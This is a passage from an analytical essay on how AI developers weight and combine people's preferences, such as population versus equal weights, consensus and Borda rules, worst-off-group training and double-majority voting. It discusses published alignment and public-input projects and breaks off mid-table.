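A team can also choose equal weights simply because they work. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how opinion divides within a country without training their method on any survey answers. Their program splits the population into groups by age, gender and other attributes that seem relevant to the question. A language model writes several perspectives for each group, and a model predicts an answer from each perspective. The program averages the predictions within each group, then combines the groups.

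They compared three sets of weights for that last step: each group's share of the population, equal weights, and inverse weights that favour small groups. These weights apply to groups within one country, so the comparison does not show how much weight China should have relative to the Netherlands. The figures are average distances from the real survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, so lower is better.

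| Model that predicts the answers | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did slightly better because the predictions were worse for larger groups, and population weights gave those errors more influence. The target is the opinion of the whole population, so population weights would have reproduced it if the predictions for each group had been right and the population shares exact. The shares were also approximate, since the program assumed that attributes such as age and religion were independent. Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule, and they do not claim to know why the larger groups had larger errors.

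Equal and inverse weights nearly tied because the weights themselves were similar. With m groups, a group with population share w gets an inverse weight of (1 − w) / (m − 1). The program used about 32 groups per question on average, so a group with 10% of the population would get an inverse weight of 2.9%, compared with 3.1% under equal weighting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if small groups counted for much more than large ones.

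The team weighted the groups equally to get an accurate picture of what people think, which is a different aim from finding the right answer to a moral question. An outsider who saw only the weights might think they were based on a principle of equality between groups. But if better models removed the errors in the large groups, the team would have good reason to switch to population weights.

### Weights that nobody chose

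A developer who pools people's comparisons and trains on all of them equally has also set weights. If group g has n(g) annotators who each supply c(g) comparisons, its weight is

w(g) = n(g) · c(g) / Σ n(h) · c(h)

where the sum runs over all the groups h. Suppose that 500 people in one country supply 90 comparisons each and 500 in another supply 30 each. The first country then has 75% of the weight, perhaps only because its annotators had more free time.

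The effect can be large when developers combine datasets. Zhang and colleagues list the size of their own dataset, PRISM and HH, an older English-language dataset from Anthropic. Pooling the three would give these shares:

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Share of annotators | Share of weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 2% | 39% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 29% | 6% |
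| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 69% | 54% |

An average HH annotator would have about 81 times the weight of an average PRISM participant. Kirk and colleagues' effort to reach people born in 75 countries would then affect only 6% of the training data.

A developer can easily correct this if the dataset records who supplied each comparison. To give a group the weight v(g), the developer multiplies each of its comparisons by v(g) / w(g). In the two-country example, the developer would give the countries equal weight by multiplying the first country's comparisons by 2/3 and the second's by 2. PRISM and Community Alignment both identify each annotator by a code, so a developer could use either dataset with whatever weights fit a given reason. The method does not work for a group that supplied no comparisons, and it makes estimates less reliable for a group that supplied only a few.

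Weighting that a company never chose can look deliberate. If the company trains on ratings from its own product, frequent users supply more ratings and so count for more, which resembles a commercial design. But their weight would depend on use instead of revenue, so someone who rated a hundred answers on a free account would outweigh a subscriber who rated two.

Benchmarks also have accidental weights. Wu and colleagues pool 28,763 pairs of a country and a question, so a country where pollsters asked 400 questions counts ten times as much as one where they asked 40. Pew supplied 86% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, so Pew's choice of subjects strongly influences the scores. Jian and colleagues avoided this problem by first averaging within each of eleven subject areas, and found that their main conclusions did not depend on that decision.

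### Whether the scores measure anything stable

All these weights apply to measurements that may be unreliable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind survey-based scores. Stability means that a model's agreement with a culture comes from the model and not from how researchers set up the test. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement with it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found significant limitations in current methods and called for systematic robustness checks.

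Findings about the effect of language can depend on the set-up. When Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They tested other models and asked them to write out percentages, while Durmus and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigned to each option. Liu and colleagues also measured whether the match improved, while Durmus and colleagues compared the match across countries. Both findings could be correct, because a model's match with Russian opinion can improve and still be worse than its match with American opinion.

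Some results are more robust. Jian and colleagues repeated their analysis with another international survey, which covers different topics, and again found the main patterns of inequality between countries. This is good evidence that the gap does not depend on one questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about small differences between models, or about one country's score on a few questions. A developer who saw a low score for Egypt and gave Egyptian annotators more weight might be correcting a real neglect of Egyptian opinion, or only reacting to a quirk in how the researchers asked the questions. Rewording the questions and reordering the answers before changing the annotators' weights would help the developer distinguish between the two.

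## Which reason do the training methods and public-input projects fit?

Once developers have gathered people's views, they still have to turn them into a model's behaviour. Which rule they use to combine the views and who can overrule the result also help to show the reason behind a project.

### A consensus that a minority can block

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The company had chosen the existing principles itself. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the team produced a public version:

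1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The team removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
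4. Software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the product of the rates at which the two groups agreed with it.
5. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. It then merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the model.

The score for a statement s is

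score(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

and the lowest score that got in was 0.723. If one group agreed unanimously, at least 72.3% of the other therefore had to agree as well, however small it was. Suppose that one group makes up 90% of the sample and the other 10%:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
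| Statement 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 0.57 | Rejected |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Accepted |

The stated reason was democratic. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* objects that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. A representative sample and an equal chance to vote both fit this reason. The product does not follow from equal votes, because it can reject the more popular of two statements. Huang and colleagues chose it to guard against a tyranny of the majority. Someone with democratic reasons can share that worry. But proportional influence would address it by giving the smaller group some principles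 of its own, while the product only lets that group block other people's principles.

A respect-based design with a veto fits the product about as well. However, the groups were sets of people who had voted alike, not peoples or cultures. The reason would seem to be respect if the team would have preferred religious or ethnic groups, and protecting outvoted individuals if it would keep using whatever groups emerged from the votes. Accuracy fits less well, because a single group in which nobody agrees reduces the score to zero, however unreliable its judgment is.

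The rule may not have changed much. The median statement scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split), so ranking the statements by total agreement might have produced a similar list.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. But its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less like those of every American political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial assistant can thus produce one whose answers are less like their own, and it would score lower on a survey-based measure.

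Participants could vote but did not control the outcome. Staff decided which statements were relevant, wrote the final wording and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Anthropic was not obliged to use the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about accessibility for people with disabilities. The design therefore fits the democratic reason until the votes are counted, and after that it is a consultation.

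### Who can turn public views into policy?

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. To gather other views, the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with roughly a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each request and explained the ranking.

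A model called the Model Spec Ranker, based on GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement, so the 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it seems.

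OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They weighed people's preferences alongside safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way.

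Some of this filtering was reasonable, since a participant who judges one political message at a time has no reason to consider what would happen if someone sent millions of tailored ones. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledges that its heavy use of automation may weaken legitimacy. It also limited the project to preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements between cultures for future research. The project therefore had no rule for questions such as filial duty, where the choice of weights matters most.

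According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version. The public can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and projects such as collective alignment. The document praises AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but helping to shape a rule gives the public much less power than being able to reject it would.

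On this evidence, the process fits product research at least as well as shared control. One of the Spec's three goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". A commercial design would include that goal, since governments can close markets, but a company that accepted democratic limits on its power might also adopt it. In the Spec, OpenAI also says it intends to train its models for users' benefit and not for revenue, which counts against a purely commercial reading. The most informative evidence would be a case in which participants clearly wanted a safe change that would lose the company money. Adopting that change would reveal much more about OpenAI's reasons than clarifying a sentence does.

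### What happens to the minority's criteria?

A successor project used the same participants to find out why people preferred one reply to another. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe how participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The full version scores a reply by adding up the contributions of the criteria that it meets, and dividing by the highest achievable total. Each contribution is

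mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root sharply reduces the advantage of numbers, so one enthusiast can outweigh 16 mild supporters. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion seen only by the person who wrote it, who rated it 10, contributes 10 × 1 = 10.

The formula does not give people an equal say, although each person rated criteria on the same scale. It looks more like the epistemic idea that each additional judgment adds less than the last, but it ignores correlation. The effective number of correlated judgments has a ceiling, while a fourth root keeps growing. Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores as a way to diagnose models and make disagreements visible, and do not claim the formula is the best rule.

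A shorter version keeps the highest-rated compatible criteria, up to four per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants had asked the model both to avoid religious commentary and to include the relevant Islamic context. The shorter version kept the criteria for a neutral tone, cited evidence, discussion of effects on gender equality, and simple analogies, but dropped the one for Islamic context. Someone who wanted to treat cultures with equal respect would have reason to object, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

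To test the scores, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the order of people's average ranking for 75% of pairs, and the short version for 76%. Dropping the minority's criteria therefore did not reduce the match with the average ranking, but an average ranking is a poor way to detect what a minority has lost.

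### The vote inside ordinary training

Few models are shaped by public-input projects, and training on paid annotators' comparisons of answers is much more common. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as their values. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, or how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative.

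The company's own model usually supplies the rivals, which gives it influence over the result. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank "stay" first, "go and send money" second and "go" third, while 40% rank "go and send money" first, "go" second and "stay" third. "Stay" beats both of the others head to head. Whether training favours it depends on which drafts the model happens to write (two drafts of the same kind count as half a win each):

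| Drafts that the model writes | "Stay" beats a random draft | "Go and send money" beats a random draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% stay, 20% go and send money, 70% go | 59% | 84% |
| 70% stay, 20% go and send money, 10% go | 53% | 48% |

The annotators are the same in both rows, but a different answer wins in each. A model that already leans towards leaving therefore makes the compromise more likely to beat the majority's first choice. Nobody who wanted equal control would let the existing system set the agenda this way.

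The epistemic reason fits better under some conditions. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that if every judgment is independent and only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. This could justify the rule for questions of fact, but it does not apply when annotators disagree because they want different things. A commercial reason would also fit if the annotators resembled the company's most valuable customers. How a company recruits annotators is therefore better evidence of its reason than the rule, which it probably adopted because it was standard.

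Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the scoring model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide spread would show that annotators disagree, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), replaces the average with a worst-off-group rule. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a separate scoring model for each group. It then trains the chatbot to maximise

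the smallest of R(1), R(2), …, R(k)

where R(g) is the average score that group g's model gives the chatbot's answers. In experiments, this raised minority groups' win rate by over 33% compared with ordinary training, and the average win rate by more than 16%. The researchers had constructed these groups around tastes in writing style, so the result is evidence that the method works but not that it would protect a small culture.

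*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate scoring models. It repeatedly gives more weight to the groups whose preferences the chatbot currently predicts worst. In simplified form, each round multiplies group g's weight by e^(η · loss(g)), where the loss measures the prediction error and η sets how fast the weights change. With η = 1 and losses of 0.6 and 0.4, two groups that start with equal weights have 55% and 45% of the total after one round. If the losses never changed, the split would be 88% to 12% after ten rounds.

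Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to an egalitarian principle, and their rule fits it. But a group can be "worst off" mathematically without being badly treated. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no model can reduce its loss below about 0.69, whereas the loss for a unanimous group can approach zero. The second method could then keep giving weight to the divided group even when its loss can't fall any further.

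The first method has to compare satisfaction between groups, but preference comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's own scores. Adding 1 to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices the same but can change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which group the method protects.

Both methods ignore group size, so neither gives people an equal say. They could reflect respect for peoples, or a concern for badly served individuals, with groups used only to find those individuals. The developer's treatment of a disadvantaged minority within a well-served group could show which reason applies. A developer concerned with individuals would split the group, while one concerned with peoples might leave it whole.

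### A statement for every large enough group

Generative social choice, developed by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Participants first give their opinions on an issue. A language model then writes new statements and predicts how well each would represent each person. To build a list of, say, five statements for 100 people, the method looks for the statement that best satisfies some set of 20 people, adds it to the list, sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the rest.

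As Lazar and Manuali (2024) summarise it in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the guarantee is that the list must not ignore a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and whose members all support the same one. If 60 of the 100 people share one view and two groups of 20 each have a different view of their own, each smaller group gets a statement. Majority voting could have given all five statements to the group of 60. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

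This fits the democratic reason better than the consensus score does, because smaller groups get statements on the list and the largest group can't fill all of it. It doesn't fit parity between peoples, because on a worldwide list of five statements, a group would need a fifth of humanity, about 1.6 billion people, to be guaranteed one. The guarantee also covers only what goes on the list. That would suit an assistant that shows the eldest child a range of views, but a company that needs one default would still have to choose among the five.

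Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, produces a single statement for a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes revised statements for them to judge. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided.

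Under the voting rule, any draft that beats every other one head to head wins, which suits a designer who wants equal control. Participants can also respond. The process is less suited to accuracy, because members' judgments become less independent when they all read the same statement. An organiser who wanted accuracy would give weight to the opinions people wrote at the start, while one who wanted democratic agreement would use the final vote.

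Predicting votes is a problem for both systems if the aim is shared control. Lazar and Manuali argue against automating the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or replacing the fair and transparent procedures that reconcile competing interests. They see a better role for language models in informal public discussion. Their objection is strong when a prediction replaces someone's vote on a binding decision, even if the prediction is usually correct, but weak when the model only drafts a text that people can reject.

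### Asking a model to answer as a citizen

Developers can also adapt an existing model to a country without consulting anyone there. The simplest way is cultural prompting, adding an instruction such as "You are a citizen of Japan". Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, using ten survey questions whose answers place a country on a two-dimensional map of values. They measured the average distance between each model's position and those of real countries.

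| Model | No country named | Country named | Best automatically written instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For the last column, a program tried many instructions and kept those that produced the smallest average distance across a set of countries, giving each country the same weight. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory funded the work, and Eren and colleagues want models that can summarise policy documents or study how other countries perceive risks and interests. Equality between peoples was not the stated purpose, despite the equal weighting. An analyst may want an accurate picture of a country without thinking its people should have any influence over AI, so none of the four reasons is needed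 to explain the design.

Results for individual countries can be poor. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different survey to eight models, including GPT-5, and prompted them to answer for six countries. Seven of the models moved closer to the countries overall, but Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. When told to answer as French, every model landed closer to the United States than to France. A French user who asked for a French perspective might therefore get a largely American one presented as French. That would fail a respect-based design and may also disappoint a customer.

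Cultural prompting, when offered as a feature for users, fits both the commercial and respect-based reasons. It costs a company so little that offering it is almost no evidence of the company's motive. Paying to check and correct the results for countries with few customers would be better evidence of respect.

### Giving less weight to unusual views

A more demanding method trains a separate scoring model for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using comparisons from PRISM. They started with a general scoring model, which they treated as a stand-in for mainstream preferences. In the full method, they first dropped most of the comparisons in which it already agreed with the country's annotators. They then weighted the rest by

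W = min(e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

where r is the general model's score for an answer and β controls how sharply the weights fall. With β = 1, if the general model gives the annotator's chosen answer a 40% chance of being the better one, the comparison has a weight of 0.67. If it gives that answer only a 10% chance, the weight is 0.11. The more a country's annotators depart from the mainstream, the less their choices count.

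The figures below show how often each scoring model predicted the annotators' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The first two columns use a starting model from the OpenAssistant project, and the last uses a newer one, Tülu 3.

| Method | All choices, OpenAssistant | Choices that depart from the mainstream, OpenAssistant | All choices, Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No country training | 58.6% | 0%, by definition | 62.6% |
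| Ordinary training on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Dropping agreement, no weights | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Full method, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

The full method beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on the older model but did worse on the newer one. Using the weights alone did best on Tülu 3, at 63.0%, less than half a point better than no country training. The method did much better on GlobalOpinionQA, where the match with national opinion rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. But this test covered only four countries, which Oh and colleagues chose because the method had already worked well there.

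Oh and colleagues aim to represent communities accurately without excessive bias towards any of them. The weights fit only part of that aim. On choices that depart from the mainstream, the tuned model agreed with the country's annotators only 29% of the time. Giving a people's views less weight because they are unusual hardly fits a duty of equal respect for peoples.

Two other reasons explain the rule better. One is accuracy about what the annotators really prefer, because a choice that contradicts nearly everyone else's is more likely to be a mistake. The other is caution, since Oh and colleagues also want to avoid entrenching harmful views in the name of representation, and a company that feared a scandal would share that aim. Asking more people in the same country would help to tell these reasons apart. If most of them made the same unusual choice, it probably wouldn't be a mistake, so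 a designer who only wanted to remove errors would restore its full weight, while one who kept the weight low would be treating the mainstream as a standard.

### Local products and national models

Companies can combine such methods in local versions of a product. OpenAI says its collective alignment work could lead to several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different perspective or value system. Its 2026 account of the Model Spec already distinguishes defaults, which users and developers can change, from hard rules, which they can't change. The company can therefore allow local differences in tone or emphasis while keeping control of the hard rules.

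Since May 2025, OpenAI has also offered governments versions of ChatGPT customised for the local language and culture, through its OpenAI for Countries programme. In the announcement, OpenAI used "democratic AI" to mean things such as people's freedom to choose how they use AI, limits on government control, and free markets. None of these gives citizens a vote on the defaults. Because the customer is a government, the arrangement fits the commercial reason, even if the local version also serves users better. The democratic description would be more accurate if the contract let an elected assembly or a citizens' panel change the defaults.

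Luther and Brown say that attempts in Sweden and Japan to train models for the national culture had limited results, and that such attempts can be expensive. A model built in a country also may not reflect that country's values. Without cultural prompting, the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China's survey results than from those of any other country tested.

Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, shows why a national model can be hard to classify. Its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only a small minority of Swiss people speak. A company counting customers would have little reason to include Romansh. Respect for a small people would explain including it, and so would a democratic commitment to serve all citizens, since Romansh is a national language. Respect would be the better explanation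 if Romansh speakers could decide how the model uses and describes their language, even when most Swiss people disagreed, while the democratic commitment would be the better one if every resident had an equal vote on those questions.

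## Can one system serve several of these reasons at once?

The developers of Apertus could let Romansh speakers decide how it uses their language and give every Swiss resident an equal vote on other questions. Each reason would then govern the questions it suits best. A worldwide assistant could divide the work in a similar way, using four layers:

| Layer | Example | Who decides | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
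| Fixed limits | Refusing to help forge a mother's signature | Whoever is most likely to be right | Epistemic |
| Shared rules | Whether the assistant must say that it is an AI when it phones someone | Everyone it affects, by equal vote | Democratic |
| Local defaults | How to describe a community's funeral customs | Each community | Respect-based |
| Style | How formal or brief the answers are | Customers, through what they buy | Commercial |

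Steingrüber and Baum also favour combining expert judgment with public input. But many questions fit several layers. One example is whether the assistant should raise ageing parents' needs unprompted. Failing to mention frail parents could do serious harm, which suggests a fixed limit. The advice affects parents who do not use the assistant, which suggests a shared rule. Some cultures treat filial duty as central, which suggests a local default. And some people would see raising a subject unasked as a matter of conversational style.

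In the invented case of three nations, the layer determines the default. (A is to raise the parents' needs, and B is to wait for the user to do so.)

| Layer | Nation P | Nation Q | Nation R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit, with three independent traditions | B | B | B |
| Shared rule | A | A | A |
| Local default | A | B | B |
| Style, if the company can afford only one default | B | B | B |

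Someone who wants A in R can get it by having the question classified as a shared rule, without persuading anyone there about filial duty.

The electorate could vote on the classification. Suppose everyone can vote for either a shared rule or local defaults. Both options give P the same default, so people in P have no reason to vote if they care only about their own assistant. If only Q and R vote, local defaults win by 260 million votes to 140 million. But if people in P also vote on what they want for Q and R, the shared rule wins by 560 million to 440 million. The organisers must therefore decide first whether people in P should have a say over advice to families elsewhere, which is the question the vote was supposed to settle.

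Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer a partial test in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They think the moral case for a democratic decision is stronger when the decision helps or harms third parties, when the people it affects cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The parents' situation meets the first two conditions and often the third, which is a good reason not to treat the question as one of style. The test does not settle whether the electorate should be national or worldwide. A national one seems reasonable for families who live in one country. But with national electorates, the assistant could stop mentioning the parents on the day the eldest child moves from P to R, although the parents still live in P.

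Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems for groups that disagree. A developer can define the groups in advance, such as by country, or collect people's views and then group those who agree. The second method avoids guessing a user's values from their nationality. Either way, separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict when they interact. For example, two siblings' assistants might each recommend that the other sibling take in their parents.

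### A floor beneath the vote

The layer of fixed limits needs a further defence, because it puts some questions beyond the reach of any vote. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target, since values that many people hold can help to keep a society corrupt or misinformed. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" with the structure of a constrained optimisation problem:

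maximise competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Competence means solving the user's actual problem, but the assistant may not break a constraint to do this better. For example, it could not falsely tell the eldest child that the parents were in danger, even if doing so would get the parents better care. Refusing to answer breaks no constraint but solves nothing, so it is a last resort. Lawfulness mainly rules out helping with things like bribery and fabricated evidence, and does not require obedience to every statute.

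Above the floor, the system adapts to local conventions and to a wide range of legitimate value tradeoffs. Kazeev and Phan count reliance on family in old age among these tradeoffs, and call advice that ignores it incompetent. They recommend presenting the range of reasonable views on such tradeoffs. This has much the same effect as default A, though it sounds neutral, because an assistant can hardly present the case for staying without mentioning the parents.

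Their evidence against aggregated preferences is uneven. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A worldwide vote would probably reject that view, while local defaults would adopt it wherever it has a majority. They also report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, which doesn't mean the respondents approve of the practice. A more relevant finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

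Some object that only a democratic process can make norms legitimate. Kazeev and Phan reply that legitimacy differs from correctness, since majorities have often supported discrimination and a fair procedure would not have made it right. This is true, but the same distinction weakens the case for the floor, because a rule can be correct even though nobody had the authority to impose it. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its rationale and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, though the communities would have no power to change the result.

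Another objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that developers can check each part without relying on public opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness against how predictably rules are applied. They add that almost any set of goals depends on all four.

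The reply explains how to measure the floor, but not why it should override other values. For example, some families hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother to spare her distress. A benchmark can show that what they tell her is false, but it can't show that honesty matters more than her peace of mind.

The floor may also permit more than its defenders want. For example, Kazeev and Phan say an AI should not endorse caste segregation. Claiming that one caste is less intelligent would be a factual error, but saying that castes ought to live apart is a moral claim, which none of the benchmarks clearly tests. That moral claim could count as a legitimate tradeoff under Kazeev and Phan's own criterion. To exclude it reliably, the floor would need a moral principle such as equal treatment, and that principle would need a moral justification.

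### Requiring two majorities

A designer can also require every change to pass two counts, instead of giving each reason its own questions. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, works this way. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a proposal normally needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so three large ones cannot do it alone.

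*New method of calculating a qualified majority*, from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, links the system to the principle "one citizen - one vote". This overstates the connection, because governments cast the votes and each government's whole population counts on its side, including the citizens who disagree with it.

An AI company could count people directly and require any change of default to win a simple majority of people and a simple majority of nations. In the three-nation case, most people choose A and most nations choose B. Neither default wins both counts, so users keep whichever one the company chose at launch, even though both counts were meant to take that decision away from the company. The rule also violates May's condition of neutrality because it favours the existing default.

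Two simple majorities would settle seven of the eight questions that Pew asked in each of the five most populous countries it surveyed, with deadlock only on divorce. If the company used the Council's 55% and 65% thresholds and still counted people directly, it would settle only four: affairs, gambling, marijuana and abortion. Higher thresholds protect minorities from unwelcome changes, but they also leave more of the company's original choices in place.

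A deadlock can encourage people to look for an option that both majorities accept. Suppose B is in place and someone proposes local defaults. The assistant would change only in P, where 70% of people want the change. If everyone else abstains and only votes cast count, the proposal passes both tests. In the Council, however, an abstention counts as a vote against, so the proposal would fail under that rule, with 420 million of a billion people and one nation of three in favour. If no compromise passes, drawing lots between A and B would at least take the decision away from the company.

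The Council also raises the first threshold to 72% of states when a proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. A company could similarly set a higher threshold for its own proposals than for those from the public.

### Averaging the weights

A company that cared about both equal votes and its customers might average the two sets of weights:

w(g) = λ · population share of g + (1 − λ) · user share of g

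Here λ is the importance of the democratic reason, from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 40% for P, 30% for Q and 30% for R. Support for A is then 46%, so B wins.

A person in R would have 4.5 times the weight of a person in P. That is less unequal than the 15 to 1 ratio produced by user share alone, but the extra weight still comes from R having more customers, which is not a democratic reason to give people extra votes. This weighting also serves the commercial reason poorly, because R has half of the users but only 30% of the weight. On other questions, the company could end up with defaults that most of its customers dislike.

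The average also doesn't always produce a compromise. A's support is 36 + 20λ per cent, so A wins only if λ is above 0.7. Below that, even if it gives the two reasons equal weight, the company chooses the default it would have chosen for purely commercial reasons.

Averaging is easier to defend when the designer is unsure which reason is correct. But the designer should then average how well each default serves each reason, which can give a different result from averaging votes. If switching to A would cost the company almost nothing, even a modest chance that people are entitled to an equal say might justify the switch. The designer would still have to decide how much lost revenue is as bad as overruling a majority, which neither the commercial nor the democratic reason determines.

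Intermediate weights are more convincing when a single argument leads to them, as diminishing returns do for degressive proportionality.

### Who chooses the rule?

Each combination requires someone to make a decision first, such as which layer a question belongs to, where to fix a threshold or what value to give λ. Conitzer and colleagues want social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions, to guide such choices. They propose making aggregation an explicit step in training. A jury would rank several answers to the same request, a stated rule would combine the jurors' rankings into one, and the scoring model would learn from the combined ranking. Outsiders could then see and criticise the rule, which is much harder when it is implicit in the training method.

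Social choice theory alone does not determine which rule to use. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule except dictatorship can meet a few reasonable conditions: producing a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, respecting unanimous preferences, and ordering each pair of options using only people's views of that pair. Somebody therefore has to decide which condition to give up. Conitzer and colleagues also leave open whether AI developers should follow the democratic norm of giving everyone an equal vote, since some evaluators may have more experience than others.

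One suggestion is that ethical principles could act as voters too. If each of the four reasons had one vote in the three-nation case, and the respect-based design gave nations equal votes, B would win by three to one. But nothing in the four reasons shows that each should get one vote.

Ovadya and colleagues ask who has the power to make such decisions. Their framework has six levels:

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company still controls |
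| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Gives advice | The question, and whether to follow the advice |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The question, and a veto under criteria set in advance |
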